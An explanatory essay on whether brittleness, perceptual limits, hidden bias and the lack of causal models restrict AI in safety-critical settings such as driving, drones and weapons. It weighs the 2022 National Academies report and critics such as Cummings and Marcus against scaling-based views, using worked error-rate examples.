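# Brittleness, Hidden Bias and Missing Causal Models as Limits on AI in Safety-Critical Operations

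## The four limits and the claim built on them

Safety-critical operations, such as driving, flying, medical diagnosis and the use of weapons, are those in which a wrong output or action can injure or kill people. Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in all of these, mostly as software that learns its behaviour from data. A widely quoted list gives four limits of such software. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those the developers built or trained the system for. Perceptual limitations are failures to correctly register what is in the sensor data or other inputs. Hidden biases are systematic errors, learned from limited or skewed data, that ordinary testing does not reveal. The last limit is the lack of a causal model, which is a representation of what causes what.

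The list comes from *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, the private institution that advises the United States on science and technology. The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned it out of concern about the state of research on people working with AI. Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people perform with machines), chaired the committee. Its 11 members came from fields such as cognitive engineering, organisational psychology, human-computer interaction and AI. Starting in May 2021, the committee had nine months to review the literature, hold a two-day online workshop and deliberate. It concluded that "for the foreseeable future" the four limits would keep AI from handling many complex, new situations by itself, and that people would have to manage it carefully.

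### How a system learns from examples

To build a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, for example, developers collect a large number of images and attach the right answer, called the label, to each. The program is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For each image, the network produces an answer, and a second formula, the loss function, scores errors such as a missed pedestrian, a wrong type of object or a position that is off by a metre. An algorithm then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the score. This process repeats until the score stops falling, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian is.

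The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a different committee, explains why this procedure troubles safety engineers. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even zero loss on the training images does not guarantee accuracy on new ones. Statisticians have proved limits on the error to expect with new data, but the proofs rely on assumptions that do not hold in practice, commonly that the new cases come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the old.

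Those proportions are part of what engineers call the training distribution, which is the range and mix of situations in the data a system learned from, including whether there are any night-time scenes and how many. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model that learned from daytime images but has to work at night, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. Fog heavier than the designers expected also produces a shift, as does a camera mounting that wears and begins to vibrate.

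Let x be the input and y the right answer. Night driving is a covariate shift because the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. In a label shift, the frequency of the answers, p(y), changes but each kind of object looks the same as before, for example when there are more cyclists in summer. In a concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. If a regulator lowers the threshold at which corrosion counts as a defect, a photograph's old label can become wrong, so even a model that had learned the old data perfectly would make mistakes.

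Unfamiliar cases can also turn up inside the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system may work. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Keeping the car in Europe avoids Chinese signs, which lie outside the domain, but the detector may still fail on European ones. The training set may hold only a few pictures of a rare sign, or the network may fail to learn some other sign because its developers chose the settings that gave the best overall score.

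Developers usually cannot check whether their data cover the domain, as the 2025 National Academies committee explained. A camera image consists of so many pixel values that every image is far from every other, so "coverage" has no clear meaning, and existing methods have difficulty determining whether a new input resembles the training data. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, also pointed out at a webinar that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*), so nobody gathered them with the eventual place of use in mind.

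### A worked example

An invented case shows how much the mix matters. A system is right on 98% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, so its error rates are 2% and 40%. If q is the share of unfamiliar cases, the overall error rate is

0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.02 + 0.38q.

In testing, 1% of cases are unfamiliar and the error rate is 2.4%. In use, 20% of cases are unfamiliar and the error rate is 9.6%, four times as high, though the system has not changed.

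Unfamiliar cases also account for a larger share of the errors in use than in testing. They produce only 4 of the roughly 24 errors in 1,000 test cases, but 80 of the 96 errors in 1,000 cases in use. If the developers work on the errors they can see and halve the error rate on familiar cases from 2% to 1%, the overall error rate in testing falls from 2.4% to 1.4%, but the rate in use falls only from 9.6% to 8.8%. Dietterich drew a related contrast in the webinar Frueh covered, saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

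In the example, the rise in unfamiliar cases from 1% to 20% is distribution shift, which depends on where people use the system, while the fall in accuracy from 98% to 60% on those cases is brittleness, a property of the system itself. If accuracy on unfamiliar cases were 90%, the same shift would raise the error rate only from about 2.1% to 3.6%. Much of the dispute over the four limits is about two empirical questions: how far accuracy falls in real systems, and whether that fall is getting smaller.

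### Three kinds of system

Endsley's committee used "AI" to mean anything from hand-written rules to deep neural networks. The committee's four limits do not apply in the same way to all of these systems.

A perception network uses sensor data to identify what is present and where. The modern form dates from 2012, when a network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier methods on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. A network of this type assigns each object to one of a fixed set of categories, even if the object belongs to none of them, unless its developers have added a way to abstain.

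A driving system contains more than perception networks. Hodge and colleagues describe such machines as a chain of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors record the surroundings, perception components identify objects in the recording, a planner predicts possible futures and picks a course, and controllers turn the wheels. A mistake early in the chain affects the later stages unless something catches it, such as a second type of sensor or a rule that slows the car when the perception component's uncertainty estimate is high. The planner may also use a model of how vehicles move that engineers wrote by hand. Evidence that one network is brittle or lacks a causal model therefore does not establish that the whole vehicle has the same limit.

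General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn mostly without human labels. They are trained to predict the next word of a text, or a missing part of an image, across internet-scale data, and developers then train them further for particular tasks. Training on so much data leaves fewer situations entirely unfamiliar, but it also makes the models' limits harder to find. The 2025 National Academies committee observed that the range of conditions these models can handle is harder to characterise for safety purposes than that of earlier systems. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that they can still produce unacceptable errors under distribution shift.

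### The committee's definitions and their sources

On brittleness, the National Academies committee wrote that AI performs well only in situations that its programming or training data cover. In a new class of situation, it may over-generalise, applying what it learned where a different response is needed. The committee added that learning on the job is only a partial remedy, since it takes time, repeated experience and useful feedback, and performance may suffer meanwhile. The committee's source was a three-page 2016 journal article by David Woods, a cognitive engineering researcher.

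The evidence for perceptual limitations was more experimental. The committee held that many algorithms still struggle to recognise objects in "noisy" environments and to process natural language. It cited a 2019 experiment in which Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed that neural networks easily misidentify familiar objects in strange poses. It also cited a survey of deliberate attacks on image recognition and a review of work on ambiguity in language.

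The committee relied on two articles about discrimination and social inequity for its discussion of hidden biases. It attributed these biases to training sets that are too limited and to biases within the data themselves. People cannot easily inspect the features and logic that a learned system uses, so a skewed rule can go undetected even when the system scores well on tests.

The committee stated the causal limit more flatly than the others. It wrote that AI "may" incorporate biases and that "many" algorithms struggle with noise, but that systems based on machine learning have no causal model. It inferred that AI cannot predict future events, simulate the effects of possible actions, reflect on past ones or learn when to generalise. It relied on a 2018 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, whose theory separates observing from acting, and also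 cited a 2021 Stanford panel report that called causality a major research challenge. Taken literally, the inference goes too far, because a network trained on past temperatures can forecast tomorrow's without a causal model. It is harder to predict the result of an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value rather than observing that it has that value.

The support for the list is therefore uneven, with one laboratory result among several reviews, essays and a book. That is understandable, because the report was about teamwork between people and machines and took the limits of AI as its starting point. But the list alone does not prove that AI has these limits.

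### One drone, four failures

Imagine a drone that inspects an oil pipeline for damage and advises the control room.

After heavy rain, a landslip has pushed a stretch of pipe sideways. The air is clear and the drone's camera captures the pipe well, but no training image showed a displaced pipe. The software checks the steel for rust, finds none and reports the stretch as sound, which is an example of brittleness. Further on, low sun glares off wet metal and the software misses a crack that it would have found on a cloudy day, which is a perceptual limitation. The next stretch is 50 years old and coated in tar. Nearly all the training photographs came from newer lines, and the software repeatedly misses leaks on tar-coated pipe. This bias stayed hidden because the test set included too little old pipe for the overall score to reveal it.

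Then an operator in the control room asks the software whether to close a valve. In the company's records, closed valves and leaks occur together because operators close valves after they discover a leak. Software that has learned only this pattern will treat a closed valve as a sign of danger and advise leaving it open. It makes this mistake even though the records are accurate and the situation is ordinary, because it has no model of which event causes the other.

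One failure can also cause or worsen another. The National Academies committee noted that inputs a system has not registered correctly can undermine its higher-order processing, so missing a crack because of glare can lead to a bad maintenance plan. Skewed data leave some situations barely covered, so the bias against old pipe will look like brittleness when the company sends the drone to an old line. A missing causal model can make brittleness worse, because knowing why a rule works is one way to tell where it will stop working. But fixing one failure may not fix another. With a better camera, the system would find the crack and still give the wrong advice about the valve.

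### The steps of the claim

The committee concludes that AI has these limits, that they will last for the foreseeable future, and that people must therefore manage AI. The committee could have been right about the limits in 2022 but wrong about how long they would last. Even if it was right about both, the case for human management also depends on people doing better than the alternatives, such as an automatic stop or a narrower operating domain. The committee itself reviewed decades of research showing that people find it hard to monitor automation.

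The forecast is less definite than its frequent quotation suggests. The committee put no date on "foreseeable future", though its research agenda extended 10 to 15 years. It also warned that its list of limits was not exhaustive and "likely will change over time". The wording varies in strength too. The summary and the catalogue description call AI inadequate on its own in "many complex and novel situations". The first chapter changes this to "most novel situations", and a page later the committee called AI systems incapable of performing adequately in novel situations, with no qualifier. Hardly any evidence could refute the claim about "many" situations, while a single well-documented success would refute the unqualified one. The claim about "most" situations is the one worth testing, although nobody has a full list of novel situations to test it against.

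Calling a system "inadequate" also requires a standard. The 2025 National Academies committee defined safety as risk below a level that society tolerates, and that level varies by setting. An error rate that is acceptable when an engineer checks a drone's reports may be intolerable when the drone can shut a valve by itself.

The claim is still in use. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, urged the US Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, health care, power systems and transport unless it has appropriate safeguards and has passed careful testing. The society cited Endsley and Mary Cummings, another member of the 2022 committee, for its judgement that AI still cannot perform reliably where lives are at stake. It also helps sponsor the National Academies board under which the committee worked. The society's judgement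 therefore shows that the committee's view has lasted within its own field, but does not independently confirm it.

Outside that field, opinions on the forecast differ. Endsley and Cummings attribute the limits to learning from patterns in data, which would make the limits slow to disappear. Other researchers expect them to shrink as data and models grow, and many safety engineers think a system can be safe enough even if the limits never go away.

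## The view that the limits come from learning patterns in data

Some researchers think the four limits have a common source. A system that learns only which patterns go with which answers will fail when the pattern is new, however well it did before. Mary Cummings, a member of the 2022 committee, is a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a centre for autonomy and robotics at George Mason University. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) set out this case in detail, arguing that machine learning supplies only half of the reasoning that dangerous work requires.

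### Bottom-up and top-down reasoning

Cognitive scientists distinguish bottom-up reasoning, in which people build a picture of the world from what they see and hear, from top-down reasoning, in which their expectations shape what they perceive. When snow hides part of a lane marking, a driver uses bottom-up reasoning to see the snow and the visible paint, and top-down reasoning to infer where the rest of the line runs. People make such guesses almost instantly and with little practice.

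Cummings argues that learned vision systems process images only from the bottom up. In her account, a network breaks an image into edges, the places where light meets dark, and learns from tens of thousands of pictures which arrangement of edges goes with the label "tiger". If snow covers a lane marking, the edges no longer match what the network learned, and it has no expectations to help fill in what is missing.

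The edge account simplifies how vision networks work. Their early layers often respond to edges, but later layers respond to textures, parts and whole objects. Some networks also train by predicting missing parts of images. The account therefore does not show that networks cannot use context, and it leaves open how well they use it in conditions absent from their training data.

### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

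Cummings sorts tasks into four levels, extending a three-level scheme that the engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. The lowest level is skill, which covers practised, nearly automatic actions such as keeping a car between two lines. The next is rule, which means choosing and following a stored procedure, such as stopping at a stop sign. At the third level, knowledge, people use a mental model to work out what to do from incomplete information. For example, a driver can conclude that a sign mostly covered by leaves is a stop sign and then apply the rule. The highest level is expertise, where people rely on judgement because much is unknown and no rule clearly applies, as when several road signs contradict each other.

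Uncertainty and the need for top-down reasoning both increase with each level. Cummings accepts that learned systems do well at the skill level if their sensors are reliable. That would explain why driverless cars gave impressive demonstrations on sunny, well-marked roads. Most driving is of this kind, but a driverless car must also handle harder conditions.

Her example of the rest is a 2017 collision in Las Vegas. A truck driver backed up slowly to gain room to turn and expected the vehicle behind, a driverless shuttle, to back up as well. It did not, and the two collided. The case is weaker than it looks, because the shuttle could not drive in reverse and so could not have backed away even with a perfect understanding of the truck driver's intentions.

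A more general weakness of the ladder as evidence about machines is that it ranks tasks by how people perform them. A person needs knowledge to recognise a half-hidden stop sign, but a network trained on thousands of them may need only skill. Cummings's case therefore depends on whether developers can keep moving tasks down the ladder through such training.

### Why more data might not be enough

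When a system fails to recognize signs behind leaves, engineers usually propose collecting more pictures of them. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". The extra pictures may fix that failure, but every other condition needs its own data, and developers cannot collect examples of situations they have not thought of. A new type of sensor also requires them to gather much of the data again.

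In the previous section's worked example, the system was right on 98% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and 20% of the cases in use were unfamiliar. Training on pictures of half-hidden signs makes such signs familiar. If this reduces the unfamiliar share from 20% to 10%, the overall error rate falls from 9.6% to 5.8%. But if Cummings is right, accuracy on the remaining unfamiliar cases stays near 60%, and a move to another city can push their share back up. Researchers who expect the limits to shrink think that the extra data also raise the 60%, because the network learns something general about hidden objects. Experiments can measure whether accuracy on unfamiliar cases rises, but Cummings's article offers cases and an explanation without such a measurement.

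Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, has given a reason to expect the 60% to stay low. He told Communications of the ACM that these networks approximate functions, which is different from learning them. Squaring a number shows the difference. If straight lines join the correct squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the result is never wrong by more than 0.25 in that range. But extending the last line to 20 gives 290, while someone who had learned the rule would get the correct answer, 400.

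Marcus found a similar pattern when he experimented with small neural networks in the 1990s. The networks could generalise a modest distance from their training examples but failed badly further out. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he applied the lesson to a crash involving an overturned double trailer. A car with the general rule "don't run into big things" does not need to have seen a trailer on its side to avoid hitting one, but he argued that neural networks have no good way of acquiring rules that abstract.

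Marcus and Cummings disagree about the remedy. Marcus favours hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules, because rules apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar cases. Cummings wrote in 2021 that such hybrids would not fundamentally solve brittleness, since hand-written rules also break down when the situation is unclear. Which of them is right determines whether the limits apply only to AI that learns patterns in data or to every kind of AI that existed in 2021.

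### Technology readiness

Cummings also asked how close driverless cars were to being ready for general use. She used technology readiness levels, a scale that originated at NASA in the 1970s and now runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has been proven in real operations. She was concerned about the step from level 6, a prototype that works in a "relevant" environment, to level 7, which the US government's audit office describes as a technology in its final form working in a "realistic" one.

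She judged that driverless cars met neither condition for level 7. They were not in their final form, because manufacturers were still changing the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Each new lidar means engineers must recalibrate and retrain the software that combines the sensor data. The cars also had not worked in a realistic environment, since they were unreliable in rain, snow and low sun, and on roads with faded lines. She therefore placed them at level 6, based on demonstrations in Arizona and California.

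Mistaking one level for the other can be expensive. Government auditors studying military programmes that had made this mistake found that 60% of the cost growth came after production began. A mature machine can also contain immature software. Versions of the Boeing 737 had flown for over 50 years, but Cummings rated the control software of the 737 MAX, which regulators grounded, at about level 5 or 6.

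Her rating of driverless cars depends on which environment counts as realistic. She assumed that the cars must handle all weather and poor roads because a mass market would require it. For a company that plans to serve only dry, well-marked suburbs, those suburbs are the realistic environment. The rating may also change over time, since a technology at level 6 may reach level 7 a few years later. This part of her argument therefore supports caution in 2021 but does not show that the limits come from learning patterns in data.

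### Predicting what happens next

Endsley, who chaired the 2022 committee, is known for her research on situation awareness, which in her account includes taking in relevant information, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argued that AI is "still not that intelligent" largely because it lacks the ability to make such projections. Decisions require a view of what is likely to happen and what could happen, and she held, like the committee, that machine learning has no causal model from which to derive that view.

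She discussed the strongest counterexamples of the time. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, worked in a closed world with fixed rules and none of the odd cases that arise on a road. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months before she wrote, produced excellent prose, but she thought it could only rephrase stored information and predict likely words.

Endsley's argument, like the committee's, is stronger for the effects of interventions than for ordinary forecasts, and she did not separate the two. She expected research on building causality into AI to improve predictions considerably, so she was describing the limits of 2023 methods rather than a permanent barrier.

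### Collapse at the boundary

The committee's source on brittleness was David Woods, whose account is broader than Cummings's. Woods holds that every system has a boundary beyond which it can no longer handle events. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes this boundary as a transition zone that may be sharp or blurred, may move, and may be poorly understood by the people in charge. As events push a brittle system across this zone, its performance drops quickly or collapses. The opposite of brittleness is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when something unexpected happens.

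Accuracy measured under a single condition cannot show whether a system is brittle. Suppose two vision systems both find 98% of pedestrians in clear air, and testers then thicken the fog in three steps. The first system falls to 95%, 90% and then 84%, while the second stays at 98% for two steps and then drops to 40%. The second is brittle in Woods's sense, although it was more accurate in light fog.

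Woods does not think that better algorithms will remove brittleness. In his 2021 lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he said that he had been pointing to the problem since 1987 and that people kept replying that the next advance in AI would escape it. He doubts this because resources are finite and the world keeps changing, so every system eventually meets something beyond its limits. He added that owners underestimate how brittle their systems are because people quietly step in to cover the gaps. A good safety record may therefore be partly due to those people.

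Woods's examples include the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 and the failure of the Texas energy system in 2021, neither of which was a failure of machine learning. His theory supports the expectation that AI will be brittle, but he attributes the brittleness to limits that all systems share. More training data could widen the range of situations a system can handle, yet leave the drop in performance outside that range just as steep. He also thinks that engineers can design for graceful extensibility, which makes him less pessimistic about machines than the people who cite him sometimes are.

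### The view in 2026

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made this argument in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She acknowledged that AI had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But she argued that success on one problem usually predicts success on a similar one in people and not in AI models, and that models struggle with tasks too far from their training data. She quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

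One of Mitchell's examples is an arithmetic problem about someone who picks kiwis on three days. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. The result is good evidence that those models relied on surface patterns, but she dates it to 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since.

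Marcus's position has shifted more visibly. In June 2025 he argued in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models lack world models, meaning internal representations of how things are and how they change. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which builds explicit symbolic models of new environments and beat human performance on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzles. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this a vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models and said the key question was now how robust the ability is.

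Marcus had similar reservations about mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the large set of new results OpenAI published in October might be a step towards general intelligence or might depend on a field where software can check every proof. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November, Marcus stressed the months of human guidance behind the proof (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, 2026). Checking does separate mathematics from driving, where a mistaken turn cannot be undone and tried again. But new proofs do rule out the idea that these models only rephrase what people have already written.

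### From cars to generative AI

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Cummings extended her argument to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. She wrote that driving systems and chatbots both guess what comes next from statistics, and that neither can judge whether a guess is good enough when information is missing. The consequences are more serious for a car, which can kill people, than for a chatbot that produces nonsense.

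Two years later, Cummings argued that governments should forbid the use of generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon. She made the argument in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and extended it to safety-critical systems in general. Her main reason was hallucination, in which a model makes up all or part of an answer. She argued that people turn to AI to cope with uncertainty and that hallucinations add to it.

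She applied her four levels to military drones. Keeping the aircraft balanced is a skill, and taking pictures within a set area follows rules. Drones do both well without generative AI. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, so changing course would have required knowledge. Her example of expertise was the decision to bomb a factory in Iraq, which the United States did in 1991. A sign outside said in English that the factory made baby milk, while the Americans said it made biological weapons, and people still dispute which was true. Whoever decides on such a strike must weigh the factory's history and the chance of deception with little time and poor information.

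Most of the paper's test scores are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 made successful plans in about 12% of attempts without substantial human help, and found correct routes in 10.3% of cases, or 14.7% with a visual aid. Its average accuracy on difficult eye diagnoses ranged from 43.1% to 67.6%. Other studies found that GPT-4 hallucinated in 28.6% of cases in scientific writing and that ChatGPT did so in 58% of cases in legal analysis. Cummings excluded preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed, and described GPT-4 as the latest model with many published studies of its reasoning. Because publication is slow, the evidence is well behind the technology. Models in late 2026 do far better at planning and mathematics, so the scores describe the models of 2023 and are little evidence of whether the weakness is permanent.

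Her conditions for lifting the ban do not depend on those scores. She wants methods that predict when a hallucination is likely and how large the error will be. If shadows in tunnels caused false detections, for instance, a car could brighten its headlights there. She also wants a new science of testing and certification, with physical ranges where developers can try systems on rare situations. She raises a serious objection to her own proposal, that developers probably cannot make these systems mature through simulation alone. The test ranges are her answer, though she concedes they would be very expensive.

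### Does non-deterministic mean unreliable?

In an interview published in Physics Today's *Q&A* in September 2026, Cummings again opposed putting language models in charge of weapons, and also opposed using them inside nuclear reactors. She said that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", meaning that their answer changes when the same question is asked twice. In her view, this makes them creative but also makes their performance unpredictable. The position paper defines the term more strictly, as producing a different output every time for the same input, and applies it to neural networks in general.

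That definition does not fit most neural networks. A trained network is a fixed formula, so the same input gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences that depend on how the computer chips order their calculations. A chatbot's answers vary because its software picks each next word partly at random, using probabilities from the network. Developers can remove most of this variation by making the software always pick the most likely word. A network that detects pedestrians normally involves no random choice.

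Reliability is separate from determinism. The pipeline software in the previous section could pass the same displaced pipe as sound a thousand times in a row, and it would be deterministic but wrong. Cummings gives an example of the reverse, a robot vacuum cleaner that changes direction with no apparent logic but still covers the whole floor.

Random errors can be easier to deal with than errors that recur. If a system answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, at random and independently on each attempt, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If the system is deterministic and wrong on 10% of questions, asking again changes nothing. Real models fall in between, because many, but not all, of their errors recur.

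Randomness makes testing harder. If a system fails a particular task once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. But the larger safety concern is not knowing in advance which inputs will cause errors, and that can happen with a fully deterministic system. In Cummings's 2023 example, a car behaves differently on the same road as the sun moves. A deterministic system could do this too, because the camera images differ. Her case for the ban is stronger with "unpredictable" in place of "non-deterministic", and her conditions for lifting the ban require predictability.

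### Claims that can be checked

Many statements of this view, such as that AI lacks judgement or true understanding, are too vague to test. The claims in the table, which date from 2021 to 2023, are more specific, but none has a deadline.

| Claim | What would check it |
|---|---|
| Cummings, 2021: negotiating with other drivers and forming even simple alternative plans will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future | Whether driverless cars make room for a reversing truck |
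| Cummings, 2021: joining neural networks to symbolic AI will not solve brittleness | How far the accuracy of such hybrids falls on unfamiliar cases |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2023: language models cannot learn about something new until it is common enough to enter their training data | Tests in environments that are new to the model |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2023: driverless cars have about twice the rate of rear-end collisions of cars with human drivers | Crash rates for comparable driving |
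| Endsley, 2023: AI will not take over functions and tasks completely | A safety-critical task that runs without human help |

The claim about new phenomena is false as a general statement, since GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of new environments while it is being tested. The claim about negotiation had some support in 2025, when Cummings reported several crashes in the federal database in which driverless cars did not back up for a turning truck. Whether Endsley's claim holds depends on what counts as help. Cummings told Physics Today that no car is truly self-driving because remote operators support all of them, but someone who counts only help from a driver in the vehicle would disagree.

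The clearest evidence against the view would be a system that keeps nearly all of its accuracy in kinds of situations its developers collected no data on. Endsley wrote that real intelligence would need to perform well in situations it was not trained for, recognize its own limits, tolerate noisy data and predict future events soundly, and these requirements could serve as a test. Testers would have to choose the situations after training ended, so that nobody could attribute a success to examples hidden in the training data. They would also need to use physical tasks, where no program can check each answer before it takes effect, and to give the same cases to trained people, who also make mistakes in strange situations.

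People who hold this view would also have to say in advance which systems count as pattern learners. GPT-6 Astra is a neural network that learned from data, yet Marcus took its symbolic models as support for his position. If every success counts as evidence that a system has gone beyond pattern learning, no result could show that pattern learning is enough.

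## The view that the limits shrink as data and models grow

Many AI developers accept that current systems have the four limits but expect further work to reduce them. They attribute brittleness to gaps in the training data, perceptual limitations to a shortage of pictures taken in fog or glare, and hidden bias to unbalanced data. They also expect a large enough network to learn a causal model, because such a model helps with prediction.

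### Broad data

The usual starting point for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial, error and reward. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are ultimately the most effective "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building researchers' own knowledge into a program helps for a while, but general methods overtake this approach once much more computing power is available. In chess, for example, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on massive search.

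Sutton added that the outside world is endlessly complex, so developers should build in only methods that can discover that complexity, not what people have already discovered. Engineers who write a separate rule for each case, such as half-hidden signs or overturned trailers, will never finish. A network trained on enough varied data might learn what hidden or overturned objects have in common.

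In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls smoothly as a power of the amount of data, model size and computation. When data was the limiting factor, ten times as much text cut the loss by about a fifth. But loss is an average over all the text, so a steady fall is weak evidence of improvement on the rarest cases.

Developers have since applied the idea to robots. In 2025, Google DeepMind built its first Gemini Robotics models on a general-purpose model and reported that they could carry out tasks absent from their robot training. When shown a coffee mug, one of them could work out a two-finger grasp for the handle and a safe path towards it. A roboticist who had devised a set of hard tasks for humanoid robots expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots managed both using cameras alone after training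 on more video demonstrations. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

In the first section's worked example, the error rate in use is 9.6%. Cutting the share of unfamiliar cases from 20% to 5% lowers it to 3.9%. Supporters of scale also expect accuracy on the remaining unfamiliar cases to rise. If it rose from 60% to 90%, the error rate would fall further, to 2.4%.

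More data helps with some limits more than others. If the inspectors who labelled the pipeline photographs often missed leaks under tar, training the software on ten times as many photographs with the same labelling errors would reinforce the mistake.

Sutton's views also complicate the case for larger language models. After interviewing him, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast summarised his position in *Richard Sutton* as being that these models cannot learn on the job, and that no amount of scaling will change this without a new design. In July 2026, Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind conceded that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. This matters for safety because a second or third example of a rare accident may not occur for a long time.

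### Rare events on demand

If an event happens once in 10 million miles, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles will have encountered it about 20 times. That is too few examples to cover the event at night, in rain and on different roads. Simulators can produce thousands more.

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo described a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). It is a generative world model, a network that produces what a car's sensors would record as the car moves through a changing scene. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, the Waymo World Model can show situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture or an elephant on the road.

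Engineers can control the model by describing the weather or the whole scene in words, by rearranging the road, traffic signals and other vehicles, or by changing what the car does. Changing the car's actions lets them replay a recorded drive and check, for instance, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

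This partly answers Cummings's objection that every new condition needs its own data. It does less to address her point about situations nobody has thought of, because an engineer still has to request a scenario such as the elephant. Other people's dashcam videos help a little, since they contain events that no engineer planned.

The simulator has also learned from data, so it may have gaps too. A simulated flooded street can look right but slow the car too little, and a driving system that practised there would learn to go too fast. Waymo showed many scenes but did not report how much practice in them improved driving on real roads. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), a simulation project for robot arms and hands that is unrelated to Genie 3, tested whether training in simulation carries over to the real world. The project generated more than 10,000 hours of synthetic data across over 200 tasks, and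 robots trained on these data could work in the real world without further training. The paper concludes that synthetic data can replace real data "under controlled conditions", which exclude most of the dangers found on a road.

### Reasoning through a new case

Developers now train language models to generate intermediate steps before answering. The training data then doesn't need an example that matches the whole situation, as long as the model has learned the parts and can combine them. The pipeline drone in the first section passed a displaced pipe as sound because no training image showed one. A general-purpose model is trained on text that covers landslips, pipe-laying and bent steel, and from these it could infer that the pipe needs an engineer's attention.

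Google DeepMind (2025) applied this method to robots in Gemini Robotics 1.5, which writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it moves. When told to sort laundry by colour, it first works out that white clothes go in one bin and the rest in another, then plans steps such as picking up the red sweater.

The best evidence that models can reason through new problems comes from work done on a computer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. In a single run of each test, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search, at an average cost of under $3 a problem, and 46 without it. The problems require applying known techniques to new cases, often by changing the conditions of a published calculation, so they test whether a model can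 adapt a method.

One problem required a calculation in four dimensions that a published paper had done in five. Astra adapted the paper's formulas correctly, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which scored much lower overall, used them unchanged. Supporters of scale would predict this, since the stronger model avoided a mistake that looks like copying a pattern. But Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems with web access, made a similar mistake on another problem, taking the starting data from a related paper although the problem specified different data.

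The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles that Marcus discussed come without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra invented its own shorthand to keep track of each game and plan its moves. R&D World pointed out that these puzzles are bounded and deterministic. When researchers gave AI agents six days and $3,000 each to do open-ended research, the agents kept pursuing weak hypotheses and wrote papers that reviewers rejected.

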